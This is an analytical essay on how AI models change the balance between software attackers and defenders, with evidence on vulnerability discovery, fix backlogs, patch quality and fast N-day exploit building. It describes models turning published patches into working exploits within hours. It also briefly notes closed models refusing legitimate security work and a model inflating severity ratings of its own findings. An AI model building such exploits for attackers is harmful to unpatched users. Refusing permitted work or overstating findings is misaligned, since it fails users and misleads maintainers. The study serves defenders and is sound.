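Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking that many reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each takes an expert half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 per hour. An attacker with the same list could check reports at random and stop at the first real vulnerability, which would take about five checks on average.

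But the attacker has extra work to do afterwards. A false positive is useless for breaking in, so the attacker also has to test candidate bugs and then turn a real one into an exploit. Defenders can often skip writing the exploit. Mozilla, for example, fixes memory errors without waiting for proof that anyone could exploit them.

The attacker's main advantage is the freedom to discard possible flaws. If a tool discards a real flaw by mistake, the attacker can use another one, but the defender's users remain exposed. A defender therefore has to check doubtful reports that an attacker would skip.

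This premise has weakened since 2025, because harnesses now test many candidate vulnerabilities before a person sees them, and far more of the reports are real. Defenders still have to fix the real vulnerabilities, which can take far longer than checking them.

### Who can start first?

A criminal can download an open-weight model and start searching for vulnerabilities the same evening, while a bank may first have to approve the supplier, find the money and decide whether its source code may be shared outside the bank. Lohn's earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists nine advantages for each side. The attackers' advantages include defenders' bureaucracy and need for reliable tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because there are no standard methods for assuring their quality.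 Attackers don't need such assurance. Closed models may also refuse legitimate security work.

Good measurements of how much time defenders lose in this way are scarce. The price of the search itself is probably not the main obstacle for a company, since OpenAnt's run on eight projects cost $1,461, but it could be for an unpaid maintainer.

A second version of Lohn's model suggests that a tool could do great damage if defenders adopt it even modestly later than attackers, say by a year. This version concerns intruders moving through a network rather than flaws in code. Intruders eventually get past every defence, but each one gives the defender time to notice them. If both sides become faster by the same factor, any single attack is as likely to succeed as before, although attackers can make more attempts. But suppose a network has ten defences, and its owner typically needs as long to detect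 an intruder as the intruder needs to get past one of them. If only the intruder becomes twice as fast, a single attack is about 150 times as likely to succeed.

With new code, however, developers can search first. A company can search a program before releasing it, when outsiders have no copy to examine. Even in open source, where anyone can read each change, developers can search before most users install the new version. Big Sleep, for example, found its flaw in SQLite before the flaw reached an official release. Developers have no such head start with old code, which makes up most of the software in use and which attackers can start searching at any time.

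### Choosing the weakest target

Attackers can also choose whom to attack. Suppose 100 clinics each use different booking software, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given clinic's software. An attacker who needs the records of a patient at one particular clinic will probably fail, but one who will take any clinic's records has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one way in.

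This gives a single clinic a reason to be better protected than its neighbours, since the criminal will probably go elsewhere. But it is less reassuring for society as a whole. If 90 of the clinics fixed every flaw, the criminal would still have about a 40% chance of success, because the other ten would be no safer than before.

The calculation changes if all 100 clinics use the same software, because one fix can then protect every clinic from a flaw that exposes them all. Many programs use the same libraries, such as OpenSSL, so a careful search of one library can help thousands of organisations that would never have searched it themselves.

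### What do defenders have that attackers lack?

A developer has the program's full source code, its design documents and a test system that resembles the real one. The documents help the developer tell a flaw from intended behaviour. In open-source projects, though, attackers can read the same code and usually the same documents, so this advantage mostly belongs to companies that keep their code private.

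Vendors who keep their source code private may not hold an advantage over attackers for long. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), expects that models will soon be able to find flaws in a commercial program by analysing the product as shipped. Web services are safer from this because their code stays on the owner's machines. When OpenAI tested models on web applications without giving them the source code, even GPT-6 Cyber missed more than half of the vulnerabilities.

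Defenders' other main advantage is that a fix lasts. A developer who repairs a flaw properly can, as Schneier puts it, "deny it to attackers forever". An attacker can use the flaw only until the developer repairs it and users install the update, and then has to find another.

Models can write fixes as well as find flaws, but they may not improve equally at both. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had three combinations of model and agent software try to attack and repair the same 209 known memory flaws.

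| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 used the same agent software, so they are the easiest to compare. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. If other models improve in the same way, each new one will help attackers more than defenders at these two tasks.

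However, an "attack" in this test only had to trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the program. Taking control of a machine is harder, so the table probably overstates how much the models would help a real attacker. The test for repairs was also easy, since a repair only had to build and stop the visible failure.

Heldt and colleagues also tested less familiar software, using five environments whose flaws and solutions were not public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. Telling the model where in the source code to look raised repair scores in three of the five and made no difference in the other two. A developer can supply this kind of knowledge more easily than an outsider can.

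### Do both sides find the same flaws?

In the example with 20 flaws, the attackers and developers searched independently. But if both sides use similar models, they may tend to find the same flaws, and the developers will already have fixed much of what the attackers find.

Only the overlap changes in the next table. The developers' success rate stays at 90%, and the attackers still find half of the original 20 flaws on average.

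| Chance that attackers find a flaw the developers missed | Chance that they find at least one such flaw |
|---|---|
| 50% (no relation between the searches) | 64% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% (attackers find only flaws the developers also found) | 0% |

The attackers search equally well in every row, but in the lower rows they waste more of their effort on flaws that no longer exist.

The benefit of fixing a flaw depends on how likely someone else is to discover it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. If nobody else would ever have found the flaw, fixing it prevents no attacks, and announcing it may cause some, because attackers learn of it before everyone has updated.

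*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) compares the harm from reporting a flaw with the harm from keeping quiet about it. Let *P* be the harm from attacks after a flaw is announced and *S* the harm from secret attacks before then. Reporting the flaw leads to harm *P*. Keeping quiet leads to harm *S* + *P* if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, and no harm otherwise. If the probability of rediscovery is *r*, reporting does less harm on average only when *r* × (*S* + *P*) is greater than *P*. For example, if secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, *r* has to be above 80%.

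Rescorla thought the true probability was probably far lower. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should have found fewer as a program aged. Rescorla looked for this decline in Windows NT 4.0 and three other operating systems and found no clear one. This suggested that the stock was very large, so two people searching it would rarely find the same flaw.

The argument assumes that people search more or less at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that "a lot of experience tells me very much the opposite", and Rescorla agreed that the question was open.

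In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, got access to about 200 zero-days and their exploits. RAND's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that they survived for an average of 6.9 years, and that someone else found about 5.7% of them each year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that someone else found under 1% of them within 90 days, and warns that the collection was small and may have been unusual. Estimates based on publicly reported flaws were higher, at 15% to 20% a year.

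Language models seem to have made rediscovery much more common. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle Linux kernel security reports, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day. Most were correct, and every day the team now saw two people report the same bug, which he said "never happened before". Another kernel maintainer, greg k-h (2026), wrote that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), Torvalds told people reporting bugs in May that "if you found a bug using AI tools", somebody else had probably found it too.

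Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once, but the invalid reports all seemed to be "invalid in their own ways". If this holds for other software, a duplicate report is useful evidence that the bug is real.

These accounts come from people who reported what they found, and we don't know whether attackers find the same flaws. The duplicates are also likely to be the easier flaws. But controlled tests also show that different models find many of the same flaws. In the experiment by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the models together found 265 confirmed security flaws in the codebase, 227 of which were found by more than one model. The best model found only 160, even after two runs. A defender who relied on that model alone would have left 105 flaws for attackers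 with other models to find.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that AI had already discovered. GPT-5.6 luna, the best of them, found 65 in four passes. One pass with each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. Twelve passes with three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66, about half as much as the four passes with GPT-5.6 luna. A defender can therefore find more of the flaws that attackers could find, quite cheaply, by using several models instead of running one repeatedly.

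The overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find is lower for the hardest flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 one, and Kimi K2 none. Fixing an easy flaw probably hinders many attackers, while fixing a very hard one mainly hinders those with the best models. So a defender whose model is much weaker than an attacker's gets little protection from overlap.

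### What happens as both sides search harder?

Suppose both sides get a better model and each finds twice as many flaws as before. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that these improvements favor attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model assumes that a program has *N* flaws, that attackers find *A* of them, and that defenders find *D*. If the searches are independent, the defenders miss a share (*N* − *D*) / *N* of whatever the attackers find. The expected number of zero-days in the attackers' hands is therefore *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*. For a program with ten flaws, this gives:

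| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days for attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If each side finds only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, so almost every flaw an attacker finds is a zero-day. As the searches improve, attackers at first find more flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders have found so many that few remain for attackers. The number of zero-days attackers have peaks when defenders have found half the flaws. If defenders always find twice as many flaws as attackers, the peak is lower but still comes when defenders have found half.

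The pattern depends on two facts stated in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed, and a given system has a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that the flaws found by automated tools might overlap more than those found by human searchers, which would favour defenders and could even cancel the attackers' early gain. The duplicate reports to Linux and Samba suggest that the overlap has grown, at least among people who report what they find.

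The model overstates the benefit to defenders because it treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. Users are safe only after someone has fixed the flaw and they have installed the fix. By early November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about an eighth of the findings it had reported to maintainers. *D* should count only fixed flaws, so a project that has found most of its flaws could still be on the side of the turning point where the tool helps attackers more.

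The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, new features and fixes can both introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say that defenders will have a decisive long-run advantage only if they find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

Nobody knows how close any large program is to the turning point, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. Older evidence suggests that the number of remaining flaws falls slowly. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that the flaws in OpenBSD were running out, contrary to Rescorla's results for other systems. But later research with more data showed that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had estimated.

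The number of vulnerabilities a team finds can depend heavily on its method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that a team at Arizona State University first found about 300 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. Better workflows raised the total to about 600, and training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. These increases give no sign that few vulnerabilities are left to find. Tony Anscombe, who wrote the article for the security company ESET, hopes that discoveries will still peak and then decline, but admits that this may be "misplaced optimism".

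### Who expects what?

Several forecasters expect a dangerous period followed by a better one. In March 2026, Anthropic thought defenders were ahead but would probably not stay ahead for long. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, judge that AI favours attackers in the short term, though defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run. They base their case partly on the burden that false reports put on curl's maintainers, although the good reports that followed also took up hours of the maintainers' day.

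Schneier expects the advantage to depend more on the type of software than on the date. New software should favour defenders, because developers can have models find and fix flaws as they write it. Old software is more worrying, especially in industrial equipment and connected devices such as security cameras, because much of it has no security team and some can't receive updates. For ordinary commercial and open-source programs, Schneier thinks the outcome depends on how quickly models learn to write reliable fixes and how quickly customers install them.

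The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects a split between projects that audit their code with models and those that don't. It guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Nobody can check that figure without knowing how many vulnerabilities there were to begin with. Removing that many would be a huge improvement, but it wouldn't keep every attacker out. In the example with 20 flaws, fixing 95% would leave one, and the attackers would have a 50% chance of finding it if their search were independent of the defenders' search.

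ISRG expects neglected projects to become "extremely vulnerable". Some can't afford the models or lack developer time, and some can't get updates to their users quickly. Others could search their own code but not the libraries they depend on, and some have maintainers who don't want to use language models. ISRG thinks attackers will find such projects much faster than before, so users will learn to avoid them sooner. It mainly recommends making audits cheap enough for almost every developer.

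However, ISRG expects the differences to shrink among projects that do use the models. Chrome has long had far more resources than Firefox for finding flaws, and models are now helping Firefox catch up.

These forecasts mostly agree if each program has its own turning point. A well-funded browser could reach its turning point within months, a volunteer project might need years, and a camera that can't receive updates will never reach one.

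## Why does fixing lag behind finding?

Fixing lags behind finding because people still do most of the fixing. A model can search a thousand projects in a few months, but someone then has to check each report, write or approve a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release a new version. Anthropic publishes how many findings from its scans of open-source software have reached each stage, and these counts show where the work piles up.

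### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of its models' 37,966 candidate findings to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports. As far as Anthropic knew, they had released fixes for 629, or 12% of the findings reported.

The first problem is a shortage of reviewers. The six outside firms had examined about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Confirmed findings also have to wait. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports that came through them. Somebody else had already reported some of the remaining bugs, but Anthropic says it also has many real bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

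Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without this check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In October it made this a regular service, announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that sign up get free scans and receive the unreviewed results at once. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, since many others are overwhelmed.

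Unreviewed reports can be wrong or repeat each other, so not every unfixed report needs a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent out nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the November figure is much lower because many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings. Anthropic also withdrew some.

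The next shortage is maintainers' time. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Most reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had to search their code and probably missed some fixes. Many maintainers were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic they had very little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to fix on average.

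Maintainers have fixed many more flaws since then, but the backlog has grown too. In May, Anthropic had counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%. By November the share fixed had doubled to 12%, but the number of unfixed reports had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

A much smaller project did better. In *Glasswing* (2026), KIberblick says that it reported 120 findings from its own AI-assisted search to 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick checks every finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can follow. This probably helps, as does sending each project only eight reports on average.

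### Why does VulnCheck count only 217 fixes?

Anthropic publishes its totals on a dashboard and keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as little more than a code computed from the finding's details, so that unfixed flaws stay secret. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the code.

The dashboard and the ledger have never agreed on the number of fixes:

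| | May 2026 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which uses the ledger, calls 217 fixes for 37,966 findings "a staggering failure" and notes that only 15 of the fixes were new since September. But the dashboard shows 208 new fixes over the same period, so the figure of 15 mainly reflects how slowly Anthropic marks ledger entries as fixed rather than how fast maintainers work.

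KIberblick compared the two sources and concluded that the ledger's 217 fixes are part of the 629. This fits the totals, since the ledger lists 4,866 findings as reported and 217 as fixed, or 5,083 in all, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087. The other 412 fixes are therefore probably among the findings that the ledger still lists as reported.

Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that it generally waits about 45 days after a fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. That can't be the whole reason, because by November more than 45 days had passed since maintainers fixed the 421 flaws on the September dashboard, and the ledger still showed only 217. Anthropic must be waiting longer in many cases or leaving entries out of date.

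VulnCheck is therefore right that the records don't reconcile, even though the count of 217 fixes is too low. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found other mismatches, including one in September, when the main ledger contained 82 CVE records and Anthropic's separate CVE list contained 70. Schneier had complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), of "something fishy about the data" and said that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

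The higher count is still low. If maintainers keep fixing about 100 flaws a month, they will need more than three years to work through the reports they already have, assuming most of those reports deserve a fix. Anthropic also has a queue of candidates it has yet to report. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report them all at its pace then. Since May, it has added about 15,000 candidates but made only about 3,500 reports.

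Delay also wastes work, because other people find the same bugs in the meantime. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Inflated severity ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first, because ratings barely distinguish between reports if nine in ten are marked urgent. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high.

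### What does a fix cost?

Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of dealing with a batch of candidates into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

| Cost | What it pays for | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| C_G | Generating candidates with a model | q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools |
| C_V | Checking and reproducing candidates, removing duplicates | N_c × h_v × w_v |
| C_I | Working out how much harm a flaw could do | N_s × h_i × w_i |
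| C_R | Preparing a repair, with tests and an explanation | N_s × h_r × w_r |
| C_T | Prioritising, disclosing, reviewing and releasing the repair | N_s × h_t × w_t |

N_c is the number of candidates and π_s is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities, so N_s = N_c × π_s is the number of genuine ones. Each h is the number of hours a step takes per item, and each w is the hourly cost of the person doing that step. In the first row, q is the number of times the model runs. T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens it reads and writes per run, r_in and r_out are the prices per token, and C_tools is the cost of everything else, such as the computers that run the tests.

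A confirmed finding then costs (C_G + C_V) / N_s, and a fix costs (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / N_s. The second formula leaves out C_I because a developer can often fix a flaw without proving what an attacker could do with it. If a team needs this proof, each exploitable finding costs (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N_s × π_e), where π_e is the share of genuine vulnerabilities that someone could exploit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $10,000, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends two hours checking each one. Preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix takes ten more hours per real flaw, at the same rate.

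| | 90% genuine | 20% genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine flaws | 900 | 200 |
| Model use | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Checking | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Cost per confirmed finding** | **$233** | **$1,050** |
| Repair work | $900,000 | $200,000 |
| **Cost per fix** | **$1,233** | **$2,050** |
| Total cost | $1,110,000 | $410,000 |

If 90% of reported vulnerabilities are genuine, model use accounts for less than 1% of the cost of a fix. A free model would save $11 per fix, while halving the repair time would save $500.

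The more accurate model reduces the work per fix but raises the total from 4,000 hours to 11,000, because there are more real flaws to repair. The new total is more than five years of full-time work for one person. A project that could barely keep up with inaccurate reports may therefore fall behind when the reports become more accurate.

The $11 is realistic for some searches. OpenAnt, the free tool described earlier, cost about $10 per reproduced finding. Harder targets cost more to search. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos that produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues interpret this as 24 to 48 findings, at a cost of at most $417 to $833 each. At $833, model use would make up about 40% of the cost of a fix in the example, and people's time would still cost more.

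In open source, the person who runs the model pays to generate candidate vulnerabilities, while volunteers may do much of the remaining work unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues want the companies that depend on a project to also pay for checking the candidates and drafting repairs, so that maintainers receive a tested finding with a proposed fix. They would measure such efforts by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

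### Paid staff and volunteers

Large companies can assign staff to this work, and they now release far more fixes than before. Microsoft released 1,400 in October, and according to Anthropic, it had warned in the spring that the number would "continue trending larger for some time". The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release. These companies own the code, employ the reviewers and choose the release dates. But their totals don't show how many known flaws remain unfixed, and each release gives customers more fixes to install.

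The curl project has far fewer people. No company owns it, but support contracts pay for some of them, including Stenberg, to work on it full time. By spring 2026, careful reports had replaced the worthless ones of 2025, but the team was under more pressure than ever. Reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, more than one a day, according to *curl summer of bliss*, a post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg was spending almost every day on them. For each one, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance and discuss it with the reporter. A real vulnerability also needed a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a public advisory.

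A maintainer can close a nonsensical report quickly but has to act on a real bug. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se), Stenberg says the current challenge is "much harder: high volume, high quality". Some people tell the curl team to ignore anything AI finds, but Stenberg refuses because this would leave users exposed to real flaws.

Instead, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. The maintainers rested and caught up on features and contributions they had neglected, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency became known during the month. When it ended, Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained from the pause, but he couldn't yet know.

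The curl team can still act fast when a report is serious. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic using OSS Scanner reported a memory flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and made the next release two weeks earlier than planned, on October 14. The flaw was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the release also fixed 21 less serious ones.

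Since October 26, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read these reports before a fixed version is available. Stenberg accepts this risk for flaws that can't do terrible harm, because the maintainers could no longer handle every report privately.

On November 5, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from OSS Scanner. The team reached these verdicts:

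| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The curl team decided that 19 of the first 34 of these reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck used that early tally to question Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings. But that rate covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, and nobody outside the project had reviewed these reports. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

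The verdicts are better evidence of the workload. The scan found 41 real problems, most of which no user had ever run into. Only five affected security. When Stenberg wrote about the problems, eleven were still unfixed. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Can models write the fixes too?

Since repair takes most of the time in the example, a model that wrote reliable fixes would save more time than one that found flaws faster. Many of OSS Scanner's reports to curl included a proposed patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Only one report was completely wrong, but following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

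Test results depend heavily on what counts as a fix. In Heldt and colleagues' experiment, models repaired most of the memory flaws, but a repair mainly had to stop the visible failure. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the security software company 1Password, set a stricter test in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A fix had to close every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does.

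Neither model succeeded often. The researchers varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information they provided. In some runs the model had one attempt, in others it could improve its patch after an automatic check, and in others it could explore freely. The patches often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Some also subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw.

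The six flaws were unusually hard to repair, so that conclusion doesn't extend to ordinary ones such as a missing length check, which is much easier to repair. But even a simple repair can go wrong in a way that a test for the original flaw won't reveal.

Suppose a model repairs the clinic's booking server by making it reject any message whose number doesn't match the length of the word. The proof of concept stops working, and all the clinic's tests pass. But some patients' phones send the word "Zoë" and the number 3. The letter ë takes up two bytes, so the server measures the word as 4 long and rejects the message, and those patients can no longer book appointments. Someone who knows what the phones send would have to notice the problem or write a test with an accented letter.

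A reviewer therefore needs more than the patch. Pesoli and colleagues recommend also providing the original report, the affected code, a test that will catch the flaw if it returns, and an explanation of how the program's behavior will change. They say that one fix is manageable by hand, but that a hundred at once create "a comprehension problem". ISRG points out that a repair can also introduce a new vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the model in the company's product for businesses drafts a patch for each validated finding, but for now a person has to approve it before release.

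Models can also help with the review. The curl team uses them to check proposed changes, and they often find another problem after the human reviewers have no more objections. But Stenberg says they also miss things that people catch, so the team uses them in addition to human review. This improves the fixes but doesn't save the maintainers much time.

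## What can attackers do once a fix is published?

A developer who publishes a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one, work out what the change prevents, and attack machines that still run the old version. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. The strongest models can now do much of it in hours, often before most users have installed the update.

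### How a fix reveals the flaw

When the clinic's programmers repair their booking server, they add a line that compares the number in each message with the length of the word. Anyone who looks at both versions can see that the old server used the number without checking it, and can guess what happens when the number is too large.

With commercial software, attackers usually have only the compiled program, which lacks the programmers' comments and most of their variable and function names. They can still compare the versions from before and after the fix, but this is slow and few people know how to do it.

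That shortage of skill protected people who were slow to update. In 2017 the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 N-days and found 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. An organisation that installed every update within a month would have been safe from most of these.

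### From a fix to an exploit in an hour

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give these older figures in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* for comparison with their own test of how fast models can do the job.

Researchers gave six models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, a model received the code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old copy but not the new one. An exploit also had to read a secret file that a website's code should never be able to reach.

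The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes to the Windows kernel. The models had the compiled programs, the output of standard analysis tools and Microsoft's short public notices, but no source code. Here an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
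| First flaw triggered after | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| All eight exploits ready after | About 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Exploits by the next-best model, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assume the attacker runs all the attempts in parallel. The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek's account of the study. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

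Mythos built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had put the fix for that vulnerability in its public code 18 days before releasing it in a new version of Firefox, so an attacker could have had the exploit before users could install the fix. The median time between publication and release for the 18 fixes was 19 days.

Windows users can install a fix on the day Microsoft publishes it, but most don't. Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues think most organisations take longer.

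Microsoft also publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which administrators can use to decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Because the forecast is about human researchers, administrators who use it to postpone fixes may underestimate the risk from models.

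None of these exploits was a complete attack. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attacker would still have needed a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. The tests also left out finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The researchers picked kinds of flaws that a program could check automatically, and even Mythos built no exploit for more than half of the flaws.

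The models also had the advantage of being told that each change repaired a vulnerability. An attacker watching Firefox's public code would have to pick those changes out of many others, so "within an hour" means within an hour of noticing the right one.

Anthropic had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, and only selected organisations could use Mythos. The study's claim that a lone operator could now do this "with no specialized expertise" therefore went beyond its evidence in June, especially because specialists had built the harness.

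It is closer to the truth now. In a September test on a different set of tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to figures from Anthropic that Willison quotes. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into attacks on older versions. The agents on the exposed server that Google described in November were already working from published fixes.

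### Fixes that are public before anyone can install them

Open-source developers have often relied on attackers not noticing a fix. Developers of some parts of the Linux kernel usually tell a closed list of security engineers how serious a flaw is, while fixing it in public without comment. The change looks like any other for a few days.

In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim followed this procedure after realising that the fixes for a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail were insufficient. Somebody else noticed Kim's change, understood what it was for and said so publicly, which ended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman describes the case in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a model can read every change to a project as it appears, which few people would do.

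Some fixes stay in this state for much longer. A project may fix its newest code and forget to copy the fix into an older version that people still use. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these backport gaps. According to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), they were once very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Users of the older version may believe they are up to date because it has no newer release to install.

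### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 someone privately reported a flaw in the library that could let outsiders read files they shouldn't. According to OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the report arrived on August 11, the proposed fix went public for review on August 14, and the fixed version came out on August 20.

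About ten minutes after the proposed fix was published, Madhavapeddy's own web server began receiving requests that tried this kind of attack. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, concludes that automated systems are watching public code for fixes. That may well be right, but scanners constantly probe web servers for this common type of flaw, so the timing could be a coincidence.

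Madhavapeddy got a more worrying result before he published the fix, when he asked models to look for problems of roughly the reported kind without giving them the details. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related problems, and his agent then built a working exploit against a test server in under a minute. Anyone who had overheard what the report was about could have done the same, days before the fix was published.

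A hint helps because it removes most of the search. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions, and 7% without them. Today's models need less help, so the difference is probably smaller, but a library with one suspicious area is still much quicker to search than one with fifty. We can't tell from Madhavapeddy's test whether the model would have found the flaw without a hint. If it would have, the rumour mattered less than it seems, and so did keeping the report private.

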